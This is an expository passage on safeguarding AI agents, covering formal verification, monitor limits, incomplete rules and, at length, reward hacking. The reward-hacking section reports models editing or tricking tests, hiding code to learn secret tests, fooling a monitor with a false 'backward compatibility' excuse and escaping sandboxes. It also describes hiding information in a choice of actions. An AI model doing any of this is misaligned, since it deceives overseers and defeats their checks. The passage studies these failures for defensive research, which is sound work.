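Even a perfect model would not settle what counts as harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context, so Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general definition of harm, which they call only a starting point. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the default and judge how good each outcome is. If the firm delays a payment to protect its wages, whether it harms the supplier depends on when the supplier could normally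 expect the money.

Ammann would mostly avoid the general question and specify which situations the system must stay out of, such as an account with too little money to pay wages. Outsiders can read and criticise such a rule more easily than the values a model picks up in training. The approach works for dangers that somebody has thought to write down.

#### Connecting the proof to the machine

Someone who buys a DNA machine with a safety proof can't easily tell whether the machine matches the one in the proof. It is even harder to tell for an AI system used over the internet. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspections.

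Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (2026) lists among its unsolved challenges how an outsider can know that "the proof actually pertains to the system in question". Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Buyers would then have to trust the hardware.

#### What the verifier examines

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, points out that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far too many for current verification tools. This is a serious problem for proving that a model itself is safe. It matters less here because the verifier in the wage example checks the proposed payment, not the AI model that proposed it.

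An agent could still misuse its freedom to choose among safe actions. If 1,000 payment schedules satisfy the specification, its choice can carry about 10 bits of hidden information, perhaps to another agent. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The agent can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Few office tasks have exactly one correct answer, so Ammann also allows a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

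Hatfield-Dodds's broadest complaint is that guaranteed safe AI has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". People now have to be convinced that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they studied the threats directly. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that this one at least makes them explicit.

Checking a model's assumptions instead of an agent's individual actions can be worthwhile. The bookkeeper can probably judge whether direct debits will stay under 9,000 euros this week more easily than she can work out how every payment affects Friday's wages, because the model is short and she knows the business. With a model of a national economy, checking the assumptions could be harder than judging the individual actions.

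### Verified software and ARIA's programme in 2026

Formal proof has its best record in software, where what the proof describes is itself made of symbols. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017 produced verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, and that expert attackers could not break it. But the work was slow. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years.

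AI is now reducing the effort these proofs require. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models had to write code and a proof that it met the specification. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that they succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also reports that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and that his team is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Ammann describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

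The largest test of guaranteed safe AI has changed direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that most of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs.

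It then dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI models might not be openly released. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, faster progress than expected proved this wrong. A gatekeeper can't restrain a model that anyone can download and run without it. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

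The programme has £59 million and runs to the end of 2027. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test the results of each. Some earlier work continues, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains and, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents.

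The original plan was to use proofs to check what an AI system does, but most of the new projects aim to protect the things an AI system might attack. That protection doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation, so it would work against downloaded models too. Verified containment software would also strengthen the weakest assumption behind sandboxes, that the enforcing code has no flaw an agent can find.

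ARIA lost a direct test of Dickson's criticisms when it cancelled the call for physical systems. Accepting those criticisms was not its reason for cancelling, and it still hopes to return to energy, transport and medicine. For now, most of the evidence that this approach works comes from software, where Dickson never doubted that proofs were useful.

### What cheap proofs change

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so people can use these proofs without trusting the AI system that found them. Formal methods were rare for decades because experts' time was expensive, and AI systems can remove much of that expense. A firm that could not have afforded 27 person-years of experts' time may soon be able to afford a proof about its payment service.

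Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but he thought major help with the earlier work of building the model and writing the specification would come only from AI far beyond human ability, if at all. AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle this, because a famous conjecture already has a precise statement that mathematicians have agreed on, often for decades. Nobody has written such a statement of what a firm wants from its invoice agent, and a proof checker can't determine facts about the world, such as how much the tax office will take on Thursday.

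People who rely on the zlib proof need to know which properties it includes. A program that "compresses" files by leaving them unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because decompressing would return the original data. The theorem alone doesn't cover what happens when an attacker sends a damaged file that no compressor produced.

Ammann suggests using AI to draft models and to show people surprising cases that a specification allows, such as the compressor that does nothing. But Ammann's essay advises against automating world models completely, because a mistaken or deceptive AI system could build errors into the model that would carry over into every later proof. Flaws in proof checkers also become more dangerous as more systems rely on the checkers, which Ammann names as possible targets for ARIA's verification work.

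The programme thesis predicts that trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proving speeds up, and it calls for people to audit these carefully. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team do this auditing for a large fleet of agents. If agents produce verified systems much faster than people can read the specifications, reading them will replace writing proofs as the bottleneck.

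### The decisions left to people

The firm still has to choose the specification. The wage rule puts employees ahead of suppliers when money is short, and a supplier might reasonably object. For AI systems that affect the public, Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the risk criteria through collective deliberation. ARIA funds research on how to do this when people disagree about which risks are acceptable.

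Someone also has to accept the world model and keep it up to date. The bookkeeper may know that a tax payment is coming or that the customer is in trouble. If she doesn't update the model, the verifier will keep issuing certificates that are valid only against an outdated description of the firm.

Setting ε also takes judgement, because we can calculate what follows from a given ε but not how much risk the people affected should have to accept. The right value depends on how many actions the agents take, how bad a violation would be and who would suffer from it. An ε of one in a million may be far stricter than a small firm needs for a late invoice, but far too loose for a company making a million payments a day.

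Once people have made these decisions, they can leave many individual actions to the verifier. ARIA hopes that AI can then work safely in fields that now require a human in the loop. The bookkeeper would no longer need to ask before each payment whether the wages were safe, though the certificate covers only that question.

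## Why rules fixed in advance leave gaps

Somebody had to think of the wage rule before a verifier could check payments against it. The payment ceiling, the supplier list and the data labels also depend on decisions people made before the agent started work. Such rules can fall short in two ways. The firm may know exactly what it wants but be unable to enforce it with a program that monitors the agent. Or it may be able to enforce any rule it writes but fail to anticipate a case that matters. Better engineering can help with the first problem, but much less with the second.

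### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. A policy gate usually refuses the call and lets the agent continue, but Schneider shows that this extra option doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

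The monitor can base its decisions only on what has happened so far, not on what the agent will do later or would have done if the emails had been different. Schneider concludes that it can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Every violation of such a rule can be identified at a specific step, and nothing the agent does afterward can undo it.

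"Never pay an unlisted supplier" is a safety property, which the payment service can enforce by blocking any payment that would break the rule. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" isn't a safety property, because a monitor can never detect a violation. Even if an invoice has been waiting for 90 days, the agent might still pay it on day 91. Halting the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid.

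Adding a deadline doesn't necessarily make a rule enforceable. "Pay every valid invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected on day 31. But the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing. The firm could instead forbid the agent to start any other task while an unpaid invoice is more than 25 days old. A monitor can enforce that, but the agent could comply by doing nothing. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

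A monitor that can also take its own actions can enforce more rules. For example, the payment service could itself pay any outstanding invoice on day 29. But it would then have to determine whether the invoice is valid, which is the judgement the firm wanted the agent to make.

Such monitors also can't enforce secrecy rules, for a different reason. An email gives away the firm's prices if the agent would have written something different had the prices been different, and nobody can tell that from a single run. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule whose violations are visible in a single run, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file". The labels in FIDES also work this way. A stricter rule still prevents the original violations, but it may also block harmless runs, as Schneider points out, and at the extreme it blocks every run.

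Monitors that run together enforce all their rules at once, so a firm can add a rule without rewriting the old ones. But whoever writes a ban on sending data has to identify every way of sending it. Claude Code's approval rules, for example, did not treat "ping" as a way of sending data.

Such constraints can therefore keep the agent from making bad payments, but they can't make it do its job. An ordinary program can list unpaid invoices more than 25 days old, but someone then has to find out why the agent hasn't paid them.

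### Predicting whether a program will do harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no control procedure can contain a machine far more intelligent than any person. To contain the machine, the procedure would have to stop it whenever running it would harm people and let it run otherwise.

Their proof relies on a result by Alan Turing from 1936. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and build a new program with two steps:

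1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches its second step only if *T* stops, so a perfect harm checker could also be used to determine whether any given *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T*, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist. To apply this result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program.

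The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers need to check only the particular programs they intend to run, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to check, and they could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

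The theorem rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and also lets every harmless one run. A checker that only has to prevent harm is possible, because it can refuse any program it fails to verify. Its only mistakes will be refusing harmless programs.

The invoice agent has a tool for running small programs. The firm can't tell in general whether a program will ever stop, but it can find out whether one stops within ten seconds by waiting ten seconds. If the sandbox ends every program after ten seconds and gives none of them a network connection, the firm doesn't have to predict what they would do, but a useful program that needs eleven seconds will fail. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this trade-off, since a completely sealed-off machine can't help anybody.

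The theorem also applies to human reviewers if their method consists of steps that somebody could write down. A computer could follow the same steps, so these reviewers can't settle every case any more than a program can.

### The park that bans vehicles

Even if the firm can enforce every rule it writes, it has to write those rules in general terms, and some cases will not clearly fit them. The standard example is H.L.A. Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park. As *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) summarises it, the ban clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", where judges have to use discretion. Legal philosophers call this feature of language open texture.

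The supplier list has hardly any open texture, because an account number is either on it or not. The rule "Pay only for goods received" has a lot, because the firm and its supplier might disagree about whether goods count as received if they arrived broken, or if a neighbour signed for them and then lost them.

Past decisions can reduce the doubt. Heydari and Leowald use the same park to illustrate the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent. Suppose a court holds that the ban covers a moped because mopeds are fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court has to treat a fast motorised scooter the same way. It can't apply the ban to a child's tricycle, which poses no such danger. But an ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the next court can decide either way, and its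 decision then binds others. A bookkeeper's rulings on odd deliveries could gradually become rules for the gate in the same way, but each rule would begin with a person deciding a case that the existing rules didn't settle.

Software can detect some of these cases. Catala, a programming language for statutes, represents a law as a general rule with exceptions. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor an exception applies, it reports a gap. Catala also helped uncover an error in the software that calculates French family benefits. The firm's gate could send conflicts and gaps to the bookkeeper to decide.

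But the invoice for broken goods would trigger neither report, because exactly one rule applies and it allows the payment. Only someone who took the phone call would have a reason to question the payment.

Aristotle discussed this kind of failure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws have to be general and no general statement can be right about everything, so a law will sometimes give the wrong result even though the lawmaker did nothing wrong. The judge should then correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have decided had they known about the case, which Aristotle called equity. This failure is harder for a program to handle than Hart's problem, because the program can't find these cases by looking for the ones where its rules are unclear.

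### When a rule is worth writing

Even when the firm can foresee a case, writing a rule for it may not be worth the effort. The choice between rules and standards, which Grimmelmann raised, is partly about when people do the work. A rule such as "no payment above 5,000 euros" takes effort to write and test but almost none to apply. A standard such as "pay only what is reasonable" takes no time to write, but somebody has to think about each case.

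If a rule takes *F* hours to write and test, and judging one case under a standard takes *c* hours, the rule saves time once the number of cases *n* is large enough:

*n* > *F* / *c*

If the rule takes ten hours to write and saves six minutes per case, the firm needs more than 100 cases before it saves time overall. Agents handle many cases, so a firm that uses them has good reason to use more rules than a firm with only human staff.

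The calculation is different for unusual cases. Suppose there are 500 kinds of odd invoice, and each turns up about once in ten years. No single kind justifies the ten hours needed to write a rule, and writing rules for all of them would take 5,000 hours. Yet the firm will see about 50 odd invoices a year, and the bookkeeper could deal with those in five hours. This assumes she notices them, which may take far longer than deciding what to do. AI could also draft the 500 rules very quickly, but the firm would then need someone to check the drafts.

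Firms may also have good reason to wait. If the bookkeeper makes a decision next March instead of writing a rule for it today, she can use what she learns in the meantime.

### Contracts that don't cover everything

Economists have studied the same choice in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither party expects delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

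Contracts have gaps because people fail to imagine a situation, or because they decide covering it isn't worth the lawyers' fees. They may also leave out a term because a court couldn't verify the fact it depends on. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge with better information fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of these reasons also apply to reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train AI systems. They conclude that mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

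Hard constraints also depend on verifiable facts. A gate can't check something that no system records, and nobody logged the phone call about the broken goods.

When a contract doesn't cover a case, someone needs the authority to decide. A well-known result in economics is that the parties do best if this authority goes to the party whose unwritten decisions most affect the value they produce together. Between people, that can mean selling the business to the person who runs it, who then bears the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the owner's true goals in full. Since nobody can write those down, they suggest giving it more information about the wider results of its work.

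With an AI agent, the last rule in the policy gate determines who has this authority. If that rule refuses every call the earlier rules don't mention, the bookkeeper decides about those calls, whereas the agent decides if the rule allows them.

Having the authority may not be enough, though. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A bookkeeper who is allowed to refuse any payment but knows only what is in the agent's summary has formal authority but little real authority.

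Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room who one day finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because breaking it could mean losing money, a job or a good reputation, or would simply be embarrassing. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

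Another rule, such as one against disturbing the surroundings, can't easily replace the worker's common sense. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn, as the worker can. This ability would probably prevent many bad decisions in cases the rules don't cover. But like the proposal for law-following agents, the approach relies on the model's own judgement, so it is a model-level safeguard.

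### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how much damage an omission can do when an agent pursues its objective as far as it can. A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the invoice agent works 12 hours a day. It spends *x* hours paying invoices, *y* hours checking deliveries and *z* hours answering suppliers' questions. The value of this work to the firm is

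*U* = ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z*, with *x* + *y* + *z* = 12

Because of the logarithms, each extra hour on a task is worth less than the one before. The best split is four hours each, which gives 3 × ln 4, or about 4.16.

Now suppose the firm tells the agent only to maximise *x*, the time it spends paying invoices, while hard limits keep *y* and *z* at one hour or more. The agent ends up at (10, 1, 1), and the value falls to ln 10, or about 2.30. If the firm removes the limit on *z*, the agent also moves time from suppliers to invoices. This adds less than one hour to *x*, but the value drops to about −2.21 when only 0.01 hours are left for suppliers, and it falls without bound as *z* approaches zero.

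The trouble may not show at first. If the agent starts at (1, 5.5, 5.5), the value is 3.41. Taking time equally from the other two tasks and moving it to invoices raises the value to 4.16 before it starts to fall, so a firm that judged the agent by its first few weeks would be very pleased with it.

In the general model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the agent's objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor that it can't fall below. The theorem needs these conditions:

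- The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of the resources.
- The agent's objective is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes, and the agent eventually pushes it as high as it will go.
- For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.
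- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Under these conditions, the person's utility ends up at *u* or below, and this holds for any *u*, however bad. The required floor depends on *u*. In the example, with *y* still protected at one hour, the value ends below zero if the agent can cut *z* to less than about 0.09 hours, or five and a half minutes. (The example fits the theorem if we take the logarithms of the hours as the attributes.)

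The theorem depends heavily on the compactness condition and applies when people need some of everything. If the value were simply *x* + *y* + *z*, it would always be 12, and the agent's focus on invoices would do no harm. The theorem also describes an agent that optimises without end. The unlimited loss comes from the logarithm, and no small firm can lose an infinite amount by ignoring its suppliers. A more realistic lesson is that the hard floor on *z* made a great difference, but somebody had to know that *z* mattered to set it.

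### Why updating the objective helps

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to keep the agent from changing any attribute that its objective omits. Any gain on the attributes the objective includes is then a real gain overall. But people care about many attributes, and nobody has a full list of them.

The other remedy is for a person to check the results at regular intervals and then either change the objective or switch the agent off. This works under two further conditions. The agent has to be efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources, because if it might destroy a great deal of *z* for a tiny gain in *x*, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. It also has to change things slowly compared with how often the person checks.

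At each review, the person should direct the agent to the task that would benefit most from a little more time. At (1, 5.5, 5.5), that task is paying invoices. If the agent takes all the extra time from suppliers' questions, moving two hours changes the split to (3, 5.5, 3.5) and the value to 4.06. Moving a third hour would reduce the value to 4.01, so the firm needs to review the split again before the agent moves that hour.

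The firm can also combine the remedies by fixing *z* at 3.5 and letting the agent balance the other two tasks, which gives 4.25 hours each and a value of 4.15. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this process leads to the best possible outcome.

The person in this model reviews results rather than approving individual actions, and notices when something left out of the objective is getting worse. The theorem therefore supports regular reviews with the power to change the agent's goals, but gives little reason to have a person approve every payment. It may still overstate how well such reviews would work, since the person in the model sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly what it is worth.

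In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that firms update an agent's limits by writing legal instruments that software can apply to each action. They call this "judgment written in advance" and accept that the instruments will omit things. For example, an agent that runs an online shop could stay within its spending limit, deal only with approved parties, and still mislead customers about prices.

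In Blycha and colleagues' design, the software sends cases that the instruments don't settle to a responsible person, and a machine-learning component learns from that person's decisions. The component can tighten the agent's limits by itself, but a person has to approve any loosening it proposes. An error in the component could then block legitimate work or fail to stop a bad action, but it couldn't give the agent new powers. Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how much harm the design would prevent.

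### Limits that need little foresight

Fixed limits can solve part of this problem by refusing every action that isn't permitted, including actions nobody imagined. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) recommends that AI systems which might look for loopholes work under the principle that "everything not permitted is unauthorized". The last rule in the firm's gate applies this principle. This weakens the objection that people can't list everything an agent might try.

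Refusing any action that the rules don't explicitly permit doesn't help when a permitted action is taken in circumstances nobody imagined. For example, a rule that lets an agent pay for goods also lets it pay for broken ones, because the action is the same. Refusing by default also blocks actions that should be allowed. If a park bans vehicles, an ambulance has to wait outside until someone arrives who can make an exception.

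Broad limits cover some of the remaining cases. The payment ceiling limits the loss from any one payment, whether the cause is fraud, a software bug or something nobody has heard of yet. In the 12-hour example, the firm could cap the time spent on invoices without knowing what else matters. The table below starts from (1, 5.5, 5.5) and assumes that the agent uses all the time allowed for invoices and takes the extra hours from where their loss does the most harm.

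| Most hours allowed for invoices | Worst resulting split | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (1, 5.5, 5.5) | 3.41 |
| 3 | (3, 5.5, 3.5) | 4.06 |
| 6 | (6, 5.5, 0.5) | 2.80 |
| 6.5 | (6.5, 5.5, close to 0) | falls without bound |

A cap of three hours guarantees an improvement even though the agent's objective is still wrong, while a cap of six hours can leave the firm worse off than before. So the firm needs to know roughly how large a change is safe, but it doesn't need to list everything it values.

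Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about far more capable agents. They study agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent achieves them. Under their conditions, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They measure this amount in bits. If *r*\* is what the designers really want, *r̂* is the objective the agent receives, and the designers convey their wishes in a message of *k* bits, then

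*k* ≥ I(*r*\*; *r̂*)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the objective reveals about the designers' real wishes. A safe objective has to reveal a great deal, so the message has to be very long.

Incompetent agents are harmless in this model. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over, whereas a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and also produces valuable results. This is encouraging for people who favour broad limits, but it is only an analogy for the invoice agent, because a payment ceiling restricts what an agent can do with its abilities without reducing them. Limits also have to apply to the right actions, since a payment ceiling will not stop the agent from insulting a supplier by email.

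People also make mistakes in new situations. When OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test in June, they were judging a situation that no rulebook had probably covered.

In January 2024, Wiles had GPT-4 translate four legal statements from English into code, and accepted all four results after some corrections. Three were wrong, which Wiles discovered only while preparing the paper. One statement required secretaries to write down their managers' obligations. GPT-4 added a test about a man called Dave, with a note that no duty should arise because he was not a manager. The code produced the duty anyway, right next to the note. Current models would surely translate better, but Wiles had run the test and still missed the contradiction.

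This was one person checking four pieces of code, so it is weak evidence of how well people judge unfamiliar cases. It is more worrying for plans to close the gaps by having AI draft hundreds of new rules, because people would have to check those too.

Because no one can foresee every case, the rules will sometimes allow a payment that the firm shouldn't make. The bookkeeper may not stop it either. If she has 200 approvals to get through and has forgotten the phone call about the broken goods, she will approve the invoice just as the gate would have.

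## Reward hacking and harmful actions the rules allowed

The invoice for broken goods got through by accident. An agent can also learn to exploit gaps in the rules if doing so earns it a better score. Suppose the firm rates the invoice agent by how many invoices it closes each day, and the software counts an invoice as closed once the agent has asked the supplier for a corrected version. The agent starts asking for corrections whenever an invoice is hard to match. Its score improves while suppliers wait for their money, and the policy gate allows every email.

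This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing the task as intended. It differs from an honest mistake because correcting the facts doesn't fix it. An agent that has misread a 3 as an 8 will pay the right amount once somebody corrects it, but telling an agent that an invoice was fine all along won't help if its only goal is to close the invoice. Reward hacking doesn't require breaking through any boundary, though it can lead to that. The OpenAI agents that escaped their sandboxes in July attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test awarded points.

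### How a score replaces the goal

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can reward only what it measures, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

Take an invented coding task. Honest attempts pass the grader's tests 30% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests passes 95% of the time. At first the model uses the trick in one attempt out of 100. If training makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, then after each round

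new odds of using the trick = old odds × (0.95 / 0.30)

The odds that the model uses the trick start at 1 to 99 and roughly triple each round. It uses the trick about half the time after four rounds and about three quarters of the time after five. If honest attempts never pass, the trick is the only behaviour that training can reinforce.

Other kinds of automated search have the same problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a 1998 experiment in which an evolving program had to land a simulated aircraft. It produced a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI that it's hard to imagine anyone writing a rule against in advance. A grading model gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained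 with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used their output to train further models, which also mentioned creatures excessively.

### Tests that contradict the task

When a program passes its tests, it's often hard to tell whether the agent that wrote it solved the problem or cheated. Zhong and colleagues removed this doubt by changing the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain numbers. The correct count for a particular range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent that follows the description will fail the test, so any agent that passes has cheated.

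The researchers made two altered versions of each of 103 programming puzzles and 349 repair tasks from real software projects. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, while the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. An AI model wrote the changes. For the repair tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original correct solution or the unrepaired code could pass. They instructed agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

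GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repairs, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Rates were much lower on the puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so the difficulty of the work doesn't explain the cheating.

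Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others found ways to pass without breaking that rule. One test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

The researchers then changed the conditions for the repairs. The cheating rates below are for the conflicting versions, except those for the hidden and read-only tests, which cover both versions.

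| Change | Cheating | Honest work on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the agent | Fell to nearly zero | Got worse |
| Let the agent read the tests but not edit them | Editing stopped, other tricks continued | Recovered from the loss caused by hiding tests |
| Let the agent flag the task for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Got slightly worse |
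| Allow one submission instead of several | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Average fell from 83% to 80% |

Hiding the tests, a hard constraint, worked best against cheating. But honest agents also use tests to find their own mistakes, so hiding the tests made these agents less useful. Read-only tests helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests.

To flag a task, the agent submitted a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. Before this option was added, the agents already had instructions to stop if they found a bad test, but GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time, perhaps because the software kept returning its failed work for another attempt. Once GPT-5 could end the run honestly by flagging the task, it usually did.

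No person answered the flags, so the experiment shows only how often agents will ask for help, not whether the help would have been good. The flag is also a model-level safeguard, because an agent can decide not to use it. However, a flag gives somebody the chance to fix a faulty test, whereas hiding the test leaves the fault in place. If the invoice agent could report "I can't match this invoice", the bookkeeper might discover that the firm's order records are wrong.

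On the puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop at a faulty test, rather than to pass all the tests, cut its cheating on the conflicting versions from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the repairs, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Instructions seem to protect much less against cheating in the more complicated work that firms would want agents to do.

Zhong and colleagues also asked two AI models to spot the cheating afterward. The monitors caught 86 to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the repairs. In one case, the task was to stop software from relying on an outdated setting name, but the altered test required the software to give the old name priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility", so that older code would keep working. The monitor accepted this explanation, even though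 the task asked for the opposite change.

### Cheating by newer models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in its scoring code. The models understood that users wouldn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Zhong and colleagues mention one of these cases, in which a model tricked the program scoring its work by replacing the function that measures time.

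Asking models to behave didn't reliably help. In figures MIRI gives from that period, models hacked the reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked them to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

The problem has persisted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating in its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes other cases from METR's work, including an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after a programmer had told it not to cheat.

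METR's comparison covers only detected cheating, so a model that cheats more subtly would look better in it. The hardest cases in ImpossibleBench suggest that monitors can miss a lot of cheating.

### Learning to please the grader

A model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide that, which is more general than learning a particular trick. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

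Their solution was to change what the model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If R is the share of runs in which a copy breaks its promise, then

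gap = R(grader rewards finishing) − R(grader rewards honesty)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader instead of the leadership. Telling a model only about the grader would be less informative, because the model might assume users wanted the same thing.

Researchers tested versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be very honest, but this depended largely on what it thought would score well.

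The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. They also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time. Still, the o3 results come from versions without safety training, and a released model might behave better.

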